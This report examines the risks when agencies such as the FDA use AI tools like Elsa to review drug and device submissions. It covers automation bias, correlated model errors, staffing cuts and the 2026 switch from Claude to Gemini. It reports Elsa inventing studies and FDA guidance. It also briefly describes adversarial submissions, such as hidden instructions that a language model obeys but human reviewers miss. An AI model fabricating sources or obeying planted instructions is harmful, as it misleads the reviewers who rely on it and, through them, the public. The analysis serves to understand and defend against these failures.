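# Risks when regulators use AI tools to review the submissions they oversee

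## What a submission review is and how an AI tool can weaken it

A submission review is the work a public agency does before it lets a company sell a drug, run a reactor or offer shares to the public, or grants an inventor a patent. The applicant sends the agency a submission, which contains the documents and data the law requires, and the agency's staff read it, check it and make a decision. Many of those staff now have a review tool, which is machine-learning software that helps them search, summarise, check or draft. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, launched one called Elsa for its whole workforce in June 2025, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists reviewing complex licence applications among its uses of AI. Since autumn 2026, US federal web pages have mostly called this technology "super intelligence" under a presidential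 order that keeps the legal definition of AI, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

Review is hard because nearly everything the agency reads comes from the applicant, who wants approval. For a new drug, the sponsor (the drug regulators' word for an applicant) runs the trials, and the FDA then evaluates the sponsor's research. The sponsor may know of analyses it tried and dropped, or of problems at a trial site, while the reviewer knows only what is in the file. An applicant can take advantage of this gap without lying, by putting a weak result deep in an appendix or describing it in wording that doesn't draw attention.

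The agency can refuse a submission, demand more data and send inspectors, but it is short of time. A drug review team has six to ten months, and few people can tell a sound analysis of a trial from an unsound one. A tool that frees some of their attention is valuable to both the agency and the patients waiting for a good drug.

### From the completeness check to the decision

Procedures vary by agency, but a drug application shows the usual course. The review starts with a completeness check. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to file an application (accept it for review), and its staff manual on refusals gives each scientific discipline its own checklist. An AI tool can compare the application's contents with the checklist and list the gaps. A person can quickly correct most of the tool's errors, but a document with the right title and the wrong contents may still pass the check.

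Reviewers also look for precedents in what the agency asked of similar products and why it turned some of them down. Search tools help a good deal because archives are large and scattered. The FDA merged more than 40 sources of application and submission data into one platform and began connecting it to Elsa, so that staff can query the data without uploading documents by hand. With any search, though, reviewers can't tell from the results whether a precedent was missed.

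Someone then has to condense the submission into a summary short enough for a person to keep in mind. A language model, an AI system trained on text that produces text in response to a request, can write this summary in minutes. Any summary leaves things out, and a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot see what it omits.

The technical check is the core of the review. At the FDA, a medical officer and a statistician examine the clinical data, a pharmacologist examines the animal studies, and a supervisor in each discipline reviews their work. AI tools can recompute a table or check that a figure matches across volumes, but they may be less good at interpreting what the figure means. In the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*, a US Department of Energy spokesperson credited one licensing tool with finding inconsistent entries across documents, but said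 it needed work on telling a parameter's safety limits from its operating range.

The specialists ask the applicant about anything they cannot settle themselves. The FDA sends out its review issues at day 74 and requests more information as the review continues. An AI tool can draft these questions and match the answers to them. The reviewers then write an assessment that gives their reasons. A language model can produce the first draft, but the draft can contain hallucinations, which are false statements written as fact, such as a description of an invented study. The decision comes last, and the FDA leaves it to people. A spokesperson told STAT News that the agency's AI agents do not make regulatory decisions, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*.

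That assurance is more limited than it seems, because an AI tool used only in the earlier steps of a review can still affect the decision. Each step relies on the output of the one before. A reviewer who starts from a summary will not question a result the summary left out, and the official who signs depends on what the assessment contains.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

Different kinds of AI tools fail in different ways. A classifier gives a filing a label or a score. Its developers train it on past filings whose outcomes the agency knows, and staff start with the filings that score highest for risk. A classifier typically fails by ranking a bad filing so low that nobody opens it. It cannot invent a study, because it does not generate text.

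Retrieval-augmented generation answers a question in two stages. Suppose a reviewer asks how many patients left a trial because of liver damage. Software first searches a document store for passages that seem relevant, and a language model then writes an answer from them. This helps by tying the answer to documents that the reviewer can open, but the search may miss the relevant table, or the model may misstate a table that the search found. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School, in BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*, expected retrieval to reduce hallucinations but thought that on complex tasks the remaining ones might be "harder to spot".

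The FDA, which offered AI agents to all its staff in late 2025, describes them as systems that plan, reason and execute multi-step actions towards a goal. An agent might search the archive, pull the trial data, compare the two and draft questions for the applicant. If the search went wrong, the mistake happened three steps before the draft the reviewer sees, and finding it means redoing much of the work the agent was meant to save.

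### Reliance, dependence and gaming

Automation bias is the tendency of people who rely on a tool to act on its wrong output (an error of commission) or overlook a flaw it did not flag (an error of omission). Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, stress that people may favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found both kinds of error. They also found that complacency, or reduced attention to what the machine is doing, sets in when people have several tasks competing for their attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. Their evidence concerns operators of automated and decision-support systems in general, but a specialist with a deadline and four open applications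 also has competing tasks.

The order of work may matter too. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that review changes when staff routinely see a tool's output before forming their own view, and that people inside the process have difficulty noticing the change. According to Stein, staff come to treat the absence of a flag as evidence of safety, when the tool may just be unable to detect the problem.

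Vendor dependence means an agency cannot do its work, or know how its tool behaves, without a particular supplier. An agency that rents a language model may lose access to it overnight. It may also keep access without knowing that the supplier's latest update has changed which flaws the model finds.

An adversarial submission is one that the applicant has shaped to get a better result from the review tool than its contents deserve. Mild forms change only the style, using phrasing that a tool scores well or laying out tables so that a search misses an unfavorable one. The most extreme form is the hidden instruction, text placed in a document so that a language model will follow it and a human reader will overlook it. Applicants have always written for their reviewers, but a company can now test fifty drafts on a commercial language model, which it could never do with an FDA statistician. If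 the agency uses the same model or a closely related one, those tests are a good guide to how its tool will respond.

Agencies' usual answer to automation bias is the "human in the loop", a person who checks the tool's output and makes the decision. According to BioSpace, human reviewers at the FDA are supposed to verify citations and confirm that the information comes from trustworthy sources. In its *Enterprise Wide Strategy*, the NRC likewise promises oversight and human judgment in all its activities. (The FDA's glossary of AI terms gives the phrase's older, technical sense, in which people interact with a machine-learning model to improve its accuracy and its users' trust in it.) The safeguard establishes who answers for the decision, and a reviewer who opens every citation will catch an invented study. But that reviewer may still not learn of an adverse result that the summary left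 out. Rodman said that human review of everything sounds intuitive, but that the literature suggests "it's not that easy". The safeguard's value depends largely on how often people catch a tool's mistakes, which experiments have measured.

### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how these losses combine. Suppose a year's submissions contain 100 serious flaws, and reviewers working alone miss 20 of them. The agency then adopts a tool that finds 90. Reviewers who stay alert find 80% of the remaining 10, the same share as before, so 2 flaws get through. If the tool finds a share *t* of the flaws and the reviewers find a share *h* of the rest, the share missed is (1 − *t*) × (1 − *h*).

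Reviewers might relax and find, say, only 20% of the flaws the tool misses. Applicants might also learn to hide flaws from the tool, so that it finds, say, only 30%. Both could happen at once.

| Serious flaws missed, out of 100 (invented figures) | Alert reviewers (find 80% of the rest) | Relaxed reviewers (find 20% of the rest) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool finds 90% | 2 | 8 |
| Tool finds 30% | 14 | 56 |

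Without the tool, reviewers missed 20. Relaxed reviewers with a good tool miss 8, and alert reviewers with a fooled tool miss 14, so either failure alone still leaves the public better off than before. Relaxed reviewers with a fooled tool miss 56, nearly three times as many as with no tool. An agency that tested its software on last year's honest submissions, and separately tested its staff's vigilance, could get reassuring results from both tests and still be heading for this combined failure.

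While reviewers stay alert, a tool that finds any flaws at all helps. Once they relax and overlook 80% of flaws, the tool has to find at least 75% just to match the old system, because 80% of the remaining quarter is 20%, the share the old system misses. The two losses probably reinforce each other, since a tool's good record persuades people to relax, and relaxed reviewers give submitters more to gain from fooling the tool. Vendor dependence can affect both *t* and *h*. A supplier's update can lower *t* without anyone at the agency knowing, and *h* can fall if reviewers who lose the tool have also lost the habit of working without it.

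This calculation leaves out false alarms and the months that a tool might save on a sound application. A full assessment of whether a tool is worthwhile would need to include both.

### When two checks make the same mistake

The 2 in the table depends on the tool and the reviewers making errors independently, so that alert reviewers find 80% of the flaws the tool missed, just as they find 80% of flaws in general. This assumption is optimistic, because the flaws a tool misses may well be subtle ones that people miss too. Correlated error is when two checks that were meant to be independent make the same mistake.

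If one check misses a share *p* of the flaws and the other a share *q*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). With the invented figures, where the tool misses 10% (*p*) and the reviewers miss 20% (*q*), this comes to 2% plus 12% times *r*. A correlation of 0.5 gives 8%, the same as when reviewers relaxed, though here they stay alert. The worst case is 10%, where the reviewers miss everything that the tool missed. If applicants have already reduced the share of flaws the tool finds to 30%, the worst case with alert reviewers is 20%, the same share they would miss without the tool.

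Existing studies compare models with one another, so they don't give a value of *r* for human reviewers and their tools. People and models may have quite different weaknesses. But they read the same applicant's prose, and a reviewer who reads the tool's summary before opening the file loses some independence from the tool.

Direct evidence suggests that a second AI model is a weak check on the first, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions,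 models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that benchmark, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures such overlap by estimating how many independent votes a group of judges is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The effective number of votes is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators are not independent either, but they provided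 between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

Buying models from different companies does not stop them from making the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker, openly available models to a panel of six frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) roughly doubled the panel's effective number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the larger panel was less accurate on this test than the three companies' models alone, at 91.5% against 93.3%. It was more accurate only on a second test, about safety, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

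## The FDA's Elsa: a language model for drug and device reviewers

Elsa grew out of a smaller program at the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, where staff had built a chatbot called CDER GPT. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA AI policy official who now works at Parexel, a contractor to drug companies, told BioPharma Dive in July 2026 that the agency expanded that program and added retrieval to reduce hallucinations. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), called the FDA's earlier in-house models a "failure" in a July 2025 NOTUS news report on Elsa's rollout, *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*.

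### The launch and the six-minute claim

After a pilot with scientific reviewers, the FDA announced on 8 May 2025 that it would extend AI to all its centers. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA teases faster approval times with new agency-wide AI tool* noted that the announcement hinted at faster approvals. Commissioner Marty Makary set a deadline of 30 June for this and beat it by four weeks. On 2 June the agency said that staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols, shorten scientific evaluations and choose sites for inspection.

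Some employees told STAT News that the launch was "rushed" and that the agency was overstating what the tool could do, according to *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule* (Al-Faruque, 2025). Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* reports that they also said the pilot had tried Elsa only on summarising texts.

Makary's main evidence for the time saved was one reviewer's remark that "what took him two to three days, now takes six minutes." With eight-hour days, that is 160 to 240 times faster. Makary did not name the task, or say whether the six minutes included checking the result or whether anyone had compared the quick version with the slow one. A speed-up that large is believable for finding and condensing text, which a language model does in seconds, but much less so for deciding whether a trial supports its conclusions, because a person still has to read the trial.

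### How Elsa produces an answer

Reviewers can type a question and have Elsa's language model (Anthropic's Claude at first, Google's Gemini later) answer from what it learned in training. They can also upload files or choose a document library, a store of trusted texts suited to a particular center's work. Elsa then draws on those documents through retrieval-augmented generation to produce a summary or an answer with citations, and reviewers open the cited documents to check it. For example, Fakhouri says the Office of New Drugs could use Elsa to quickly compile a history of regulatory submissions, which can span years.

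People who disagree about Elsa are often describing different modes. At an industry conference in June 2025, Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, said that when staff work on documents, the system forces citations and "can't hallucinate". RAPS's *FDA* (2025), a news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, includes his later qualification that staff who use the plain model without a document library may get hallucinations, as with any other language model.

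Even the qualified claim is too strong, because a model can still misstate a document it cites. Walsh also relied on the staff, calling them "really brilliant people" who notice when something isn't right, and on the many people who look at a document before the FDA sends it out. These checks are a reasonable defence against crude errors but a weaker one against subtle errors, because complacency affects experts too, as Parasuraman and Manzey found.

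Accounts from the first week suggest that Elsa is more reliable when it works from supplied documents. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a reviewer who uploaded test reports, asked Elsa about them, compared them with international standards and then checked the answers, finding two minor mistakes. When two senior officials asked who held the agency's top jobs, presumably without supplying a document, Elsa named the previous commissioner, Robert Califf, and a chief counsel who had left in 2021. The model's knowledge cutoff was April 2024, which explains the first error but not the second.

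### Invented studies and the agency's reply

In July 2025 CNN published interviews with six current and former FDA employees. Some found Elsa helpful for meeting notes and summaries, but three said it made up studies or misrepresented real ones, as Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* recounts. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one employee said. Staff had tested it with basic questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class the agency had approved for children, and got confident wrong answers.

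A reviewer told NOTUS the following week that they had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies because it also made up FDA guidance, the documents in which the agency explains what it expects of applicants. One invented passage was so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for the guidance. Part of this account is second-hand, since the reviewer was relaying what those colleagues had said.

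Invented documents waste time, but a reviewer who looks for one will soon discover that it doesn't exist. A false description of a real study is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to read the study. Omissions are also harder to catch. In CNN's example, a one-paragraph summary of a 20-page paper on a new drug, the reviewer would have to read the paper to find what was left out.

Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) reports that Makary told CNN he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use the tool. He accepted that Elsa, like other language models, could "potentially hallucinate". FDA spokesperson William Maloney said CNN had mischaracterised what the agency told it and had relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. Gizmodo asked Maloney what CNN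 had got wrong and received no answer. HHS then told NOTUS that anyone versed in language models knows they "inherently hallucinate", and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

Maloney's complaint about versions has some merit, because Walsh's team was changing the tool every month and a former employee may well have described an old version. But it can't explain everything, because the reviewer who spoke to NOTUS was still at the agency. These accounts can't establish an error rate, since they come from a handful of people who remember bad answers and one reviewer who found two small mistakes.

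### What Elsa could read

Published accounts from 2025 seem to disagree about whether Elsa had access to submissions. The FDA said at the launch that Elsa gave staff access to internal documents and was already speeding up reviews. Seven weeks later, NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025), which carried CNN's story, reported that Elsa lacked access to many of the documents needed to judge products under review. The reviewer who spoke to NOTUS said that Elsa had no access to agency files, because of concerns about patient privacy and because the FDA did not want Anthropic's engineers to see them.

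The reviewer with the test reports had uploaded them in the first days after the launch. So Elsa could read whatever part of a submission a reviewer gave it and could search the document libraries, but it could not retrieve the rest of the submission from the agency's archive. In May 2026, Walsh likewise said that under the old arrangement staff "would bring data to Elsa". Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, also writes that through versions 2.0 and 3.0, staff had to gather data and enter it by hand. In 2025, the tool could therefore help with a premarket review without having access to the whole submission.

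This was tedious for reviewers, but someone who has to find and upload each file knows which files the answer came from and has a fair idea of what they left out.

### Agents, Elsa 4.0 and HALO

In December 2025 the FDA offered staff AI agents for tasks including meeting management, premarket reviews, inspections and "review validation". Use was optional, and the agency invited employees to build their own agents over two months and demonstrate them in January 2026. It published no trial results and did not explain what review validation involves. If it means checking a finished review that another language model helped write, the agent may repeat that model's mistakes, for the reasons given in Kim and colleagues' comparison of models.

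The agency made a bigger change on 6 May 2026, when it released Elsa 4.0 and announced HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), its merged platform for submission data. "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data," Walsh said in the FDA announcement. Elsa was not yet fully connected to the data, but Walsh expected it to become the main way into the FDA's systems "soon".

Athni gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who may need earlier submissions to the agency, its clearances of similar devices, the main clinical trial and a database of reports about devices that malfunctioned or hurt someone. HALO lets the reviewer put one question to all of these sources at once instead of searching several systems. Elsa 4.0 can also turn scanned pages into text, so reviewers can search old paper files, and it can analyse figures and draw charts.

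The next day, Sridhar Mantha, then the acting chief information officer, told the Food and Drug Law Institute's annual conference how Elsa reaches the data. It uses retrieval and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside data and software. According to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026), this lets the agency keep an audit trail, so staff can trace an answer to its sources.

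An audit trail is better than a chatbot's unsupported assertion. It helps less with omissions, which are harder to notice now that the software chooses the files. Athni adds that on a single platform, a retrieval error can spread through the whole review instead of staying within one query.

HALO also raises a question about trade secrets, because the FDA may not use one sponsor's application to inform its review of another's. The agency stresses that it does not train Elsa on submissions, but a model can retrieve a file without being trained on it. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Mantha as saying that the data are "compartmentalized and segmented by center". That would separate drug files from device files, but not the files of two rival drug makers, which go to the same center. The FDA has other access controls, but Turow still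 worries that staff will accidentally combine sources that the clumsiness of the old systems used to keep separate.

Officials at the conference acknowledged the tools' limitations. Steven Musser, an associate commissioner in the foods program, said that AI does not interpret the quality of scientific evidence. It may report that 100 papers describe a substance as dangerous and three do not, without assessing whether the three were better studies. Its answers can also vary from one query to the next. The first limitation is serious for drug reviewers, who may have to give one well-run trial more weight than a dozen poor ones.

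FDA officials had said that the agency did not use AI for enforcement or external communications. But according to Turow, their colleagues acknowledged at the conference that they had used it in connection with warning letters about promotional materials.

Companies are already preparing for AI-assisted review. Turow, who writes for a law firm with clients in the industry, advises them to run a submission through AI before filing it and address whatever it flags. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* suggests consistent terminology, tighter cross-references and conclusions that a reviewer can trace to the underlying tables. Fakhouri wants the FDA to disclose more about its tools so that sponsors can label their data to suit those tools. Most of these changes should also make submissions easier for people to read. Companies could also use AI to test adversarial submissions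 before filing, though this is not a documented practice at the FDA.

### How many staff use it, and how many staff are left

Officials have given three figures for the use of AI at the FDA. They do not form a trend, because each counts something different.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About 6,000 people | Staff using Elsa in an average week since the launch |
| December 2025 | More than 70% | All FDA staff who used Elsa voluntarily, with no period stated |
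| April 2026 | More than 90% | Reviewers using "AI tools", which need not mean Elsa |

The first figure is Walsh's and the second comes from internal agency data. On the 70% measure, someone who tried Elsa once may count the same as someone who uses it every day. The third comes from Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who told the House Ways and Means Committee that more than 90% of reviewers were using AI to accelerate drug approvals. Both Hogan Lovells and Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months* report the testimony, which doesn't distinguish between using AI to tidy up meeting notes and using it to analyse a trial. The agency says use is voluntary, so high use suggests that staff find the tools worth opening, but it isn't evidence that the answers are right.

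The workload partly determines how free the choice is. Athni notes that HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, two months before Elsa's launch, and began to rehire some in May. The agency was also facing a possible 4% budget cut, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA, facing 4% budget cut, launches generative AI tool Elsa*. By spring 2026, its workforce was roughly 20% smaller than in early 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA names acting director of vaccines and biologics center*.

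The FDA still has staffing gaps. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in November that the agency was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions and that companies were finding it harder to deal with. The FDA has said it is filling 1,050 positions, some of them for reviewers, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*. Even before the 2025 layoffs, difficulty in recruiting, retaining and training staff had led to deficiencies in the FDA's oversight, according to *FDA* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress.

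FDA officials say staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information for a review. If a fifth of the staff leave and the workload stays the same, the same work has to be done in 20% less staff time. Elsa would then have to cut the gathering from roughly 50% of the old total to 30%, a reduction of two-fifths, just to keep output where it was. Any time reviewers spend checking Elsa's output reduces that saving, and checking is also the easiest part of the job for a hurried reviewer to shorten without anyone noticing. The layoffs were uneven, so the true figure for a given review team could be higher or lower. Still, a good part of the time officials hope to free for science may go to covering for people who have left.

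No study has measured whether short-staffed FDA teams rely on Elsa more than others do. Athni worries that sudden cuts could leave the agency with a tool whose output it cannot consistently verify.

### The case for Elsa

The best argument for Elsa is that reviewers spend much of their day on work that needs little scientific judgment. Before a specialist can assess anything, someone has to collect the relevant guidance, the product's regulatory history and the right parts of the submission. Tiffany Branch, who directs the FDA's Office of Management and Enterprise Services, said that AI also lets the agency process public records requests 85% more efficiently. The agency receives 12,000 of these a year, and the number grows by 20% annually. Reports from the FDA's Sentinel safety monitoring system took three to four weeks at best, and Walsh hoped AI might produce them in real time. Elsa was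 also cheap at first, costing $12,000 for its first four weeks, according to an internal slide leaked to Gizmodo.

Robert Califf, who ran the FDA before Makary, supports its use of AI. His support carries more weight than a current official's because he had no reason to flatter the new leadership. He told NOTUS that concern about conflicts of interest had kept the agency from taking full advantage of AI during his tenure. He wanted reviewers to spend less time on tedious tasks and more on talking to companies and checking their data for possible fabrication. That would be a considerable gain for an agency that depends on what applicants choose to send. His support was conditional on someone evaluating the tools "all along the way" and keeping favouritism out of the choice of partners.

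Reviewers are less hostile to AI than the headlines of July 2025 suggest. The reviewer who complained to NOTUS about invented guidance also expected a productive collaboration with AI companies in the long run, with AI as "just another tool in our toolbox".

The main objection is that gathering evidence may be hard to separate cleanly from judging it. A reviewer who reads through old submissions learns things about a product that nobody thought to ask about. Athni warns that reviewers with less direct contact with the primary evidence may gradually lose the ability to spot errors unaided. That risk probably depends on the task. Retyping scanned tables makes few people better toxicologists, but reading animal studies in full is a large part of how toxicologists learn to question them.

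### What the FDA has and has not measured

As of early December 2026, no published test or error rate shows how accurate Elsa is at review work. Neither the GAO nor the HHS inspector general has published an audit of it. The GAO report on staffing covers the agency's responsibilities and funding. No one has publicly traced an approval or a rejection to a mistake by the tool.

The FDA tests its language models internally with an automated framework called REN Bench, which checks their output against the agency's own datasets, but it has not published scores. The closest public figure is the 98% accuracy that officials claimed for AI-assisted redaction, in which software blacks out confidential business information before the agency releases a record. Redaction is a different task from reviewing a drug, and the figure has no stated unit. If it refers to passages, the software would mishandle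 about 20 in a release with 1,000 confidential passages, which might matter a great deal to the company that owned them.

Outside researchers have come closer to a proper test. Russ Altman of Stanford and colleagues worked with the FDA's Office of Generic Drugs on a benchmark for language models that answer questions about drug labels. Altman presented it in the FDA webcast *Large Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels* (2026). The benchmark doesn't test Elsa, and labels are shorter and more orderly than full applications. But it shows that the agency's experts can help write questions with known answers and score a model on them. The FDA could test Elsa in a similar way by having it summarize closed applications in which reviewers found serious problems, then counting how many of those problems appear in the summaries.

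Since April 2026 the FDA has used AI to pick out low-risk facilities for one-day inspections. It had completed more than 40 by May, and most ended with no action needed, according to Sidley. That could be because the AI chose well or because a one-day visit finds less than a longer one. The FDA would have to give some of the same sites a full inspection to find out which.

The absence of a known bad decision is only mildly reassuring, because the errors staff have described are all ones that somebody caught. If a summary left out a safety signal and nobody noticed, journalists would have no complaint to report, and outsiders cannot look for such cases without knowing which reviews Elsa contributed to. Fakhouri told BioPharma Dive that the agency is still not transparent about how it uses AI.

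### New leadership

Elsa's chief promoters left soon after version 4.0 appeared. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Kyle Diamantas, the FDA's top food official, took over temporarily, as BioSpace's *Makary's reforms will live on at FDA even as leadership turns over* reported. By late July, Walsh and Mantha had also left. Fakhouri said it was unclear who now governed AI across the agency, and noticed that the officials who spoke about it at conferences all represented individual divisions. She thought this might mean a return to separate tools for each department. Diamantas called AI a top priority. Makary had made the six-minute claim in a video, and Diamantas confirmed that his predecessor's informal statements were not official policy.

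In September HHS appointed Jared Seehafer as the FDA's first deputy commissioner for technology and AI, to set strategy for the whole agency. Seehafer had joined as a senior adviser in August 2025 and had earlier co-founded a company that makes quality-management software, according to *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The post of commissioner is less settled, as the administration withdrew its nominee at the last moment in November (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). Fakhouri expects the FDA to become more open about its tools eventually, but only if someone in its leadership wants that, and Seehafer is now the obvious person to decide.

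## The 2026 order to stop using Claude and what it showed about vendor dependence

The most abrupt change to the FDA's Elsa came on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, whose language model Claude had powered Elsa since its launch. The order arose from a dispute over weapons and surveillance, but the agencies that review drugs, reactors and securities also lost access to a model they were using or hoped to use.

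### The directive and the agencies' response

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin recounts what followed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. On the afternoon of the 27th, the president posted a directive on social media telling agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but allowing a six-month phase-out for those "like the Department of War" already using them. About an hour later Hegseth announced that his department would label Anthropic a supply-chain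 risk.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acted the next day, a Saturday. It rejected a request to authorise a Claude model, saying that use of the model was "strictly prohibited". Because the model was still awaiting authorisation, the agency may have lost a tool it was considering rather than one it relied on. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees company filings, gave instructions to "pull Claude off the website" so that nobody could see or use it. It is unclear how much reviewers at either agency had used Claude on submissions.

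On 2 March, HHS told employees they could no longer log in to Claude through the department's system, though they could still use OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. HHS also instructed staff that day to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it had not yet worked out which tasks relied on Claude.

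The FDA moved a little more gradually. One employee still had Claude inside Elsa just after the HHS email arrived. The agency announced in a banner on an internal website that Gemini was already available in Elsa and would become its "primary model going forward". The employee told NOTUS that there was no substitute for Claude for serious scientific work. The FDA had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and the employee said the change would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

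The directive also reached the FDA through a contractor. Judge Lin describes a company that had a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic and switched to a competing model to serve an FDA contract. She doesn't name the company or the project, so it's unclear whether the project was Elsa. An agency can depend on a model through its suppliers even if it never bought the model itself.

### What the government argued and how the courts ruled

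The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could degrade as Anthropic fed it new data. He said the Pentagon would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that Anthropic had taken the dispute to the press.

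Anthropic replied with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down after handing it over to the Pentagon or its main contractor. The government then dropped its claim about backdoor access and argued instead that Anthropic might plant flaws in a future version. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which implies that an agency worried about opacity gains little by changing supplier.

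In the same court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), issued on 26 March, Judge Lin barred the agencies from carrying out the directive but left them free to change suppliers for lawful reasons of their own. On 27 August she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. HHS, the NRC and the SEC lost on both points. The NRC also lost on a narrower claim about unauthorised sanctions, but HHS and the SEC won on it because the evidence did not show that their steps against Claude were final decisions.

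A second case went against Anthropic. The Pentagon had also excluded the company under a different law, from 2018, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that decision by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's opinions about AI regulation. At the May hearing, the two judges in the majority had suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough for the exclusion, according to *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

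Neither dispute is over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so. The government's appeal against the March injunction was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The label that the D.C. Circuit upheld applies to the military and its contractors, so for now the FDA, the NRC and the SEC may choose whether to use Claude. It is unclear whether the FDA returned to Claude after the injunction. Its banner in March indicated that Gemini would be Elsa's main model from then on.

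### Why a different model makes different mistakes

When an agency changes its language model, it gets different answers even if it changes nothing else, unlike when it changes its internet provider and the web pages stay the same.

*FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026) describes Elsa as a custom retrieval system that the consulting firm Deloitte built in Amazon's government cloud, with document stores, search software and prompt templates all tuned to Claude. Chew and Yang work for the law firm Husch Blackwell or its consulting arm, and wrote for companies that run clinical trials.

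Search software of this kind converts the reviewer's question and the stored passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A prompt template then gives the language model standing instructions, such as to cite a page for every claim. Developers refine these instructions largely by trial and error, and a new model may follow the same words differently. For example, it might write shorter summaries and leave out a result that the old model would have kept.

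The FDA could probably have replaced Claude without re-engineering and revalidating the entire system, which Chew and Yang conclude would be necessary. The search step doesn't depend on which model writes the answer, so the FDA could have kept its document index unless it had to move to another company's cloud. Gemini was also already running inside Elsa when the directive came. But the FDA could not assume that instructions written for Claude would work equally well with Gemini, or that test results for one model applied to the other.

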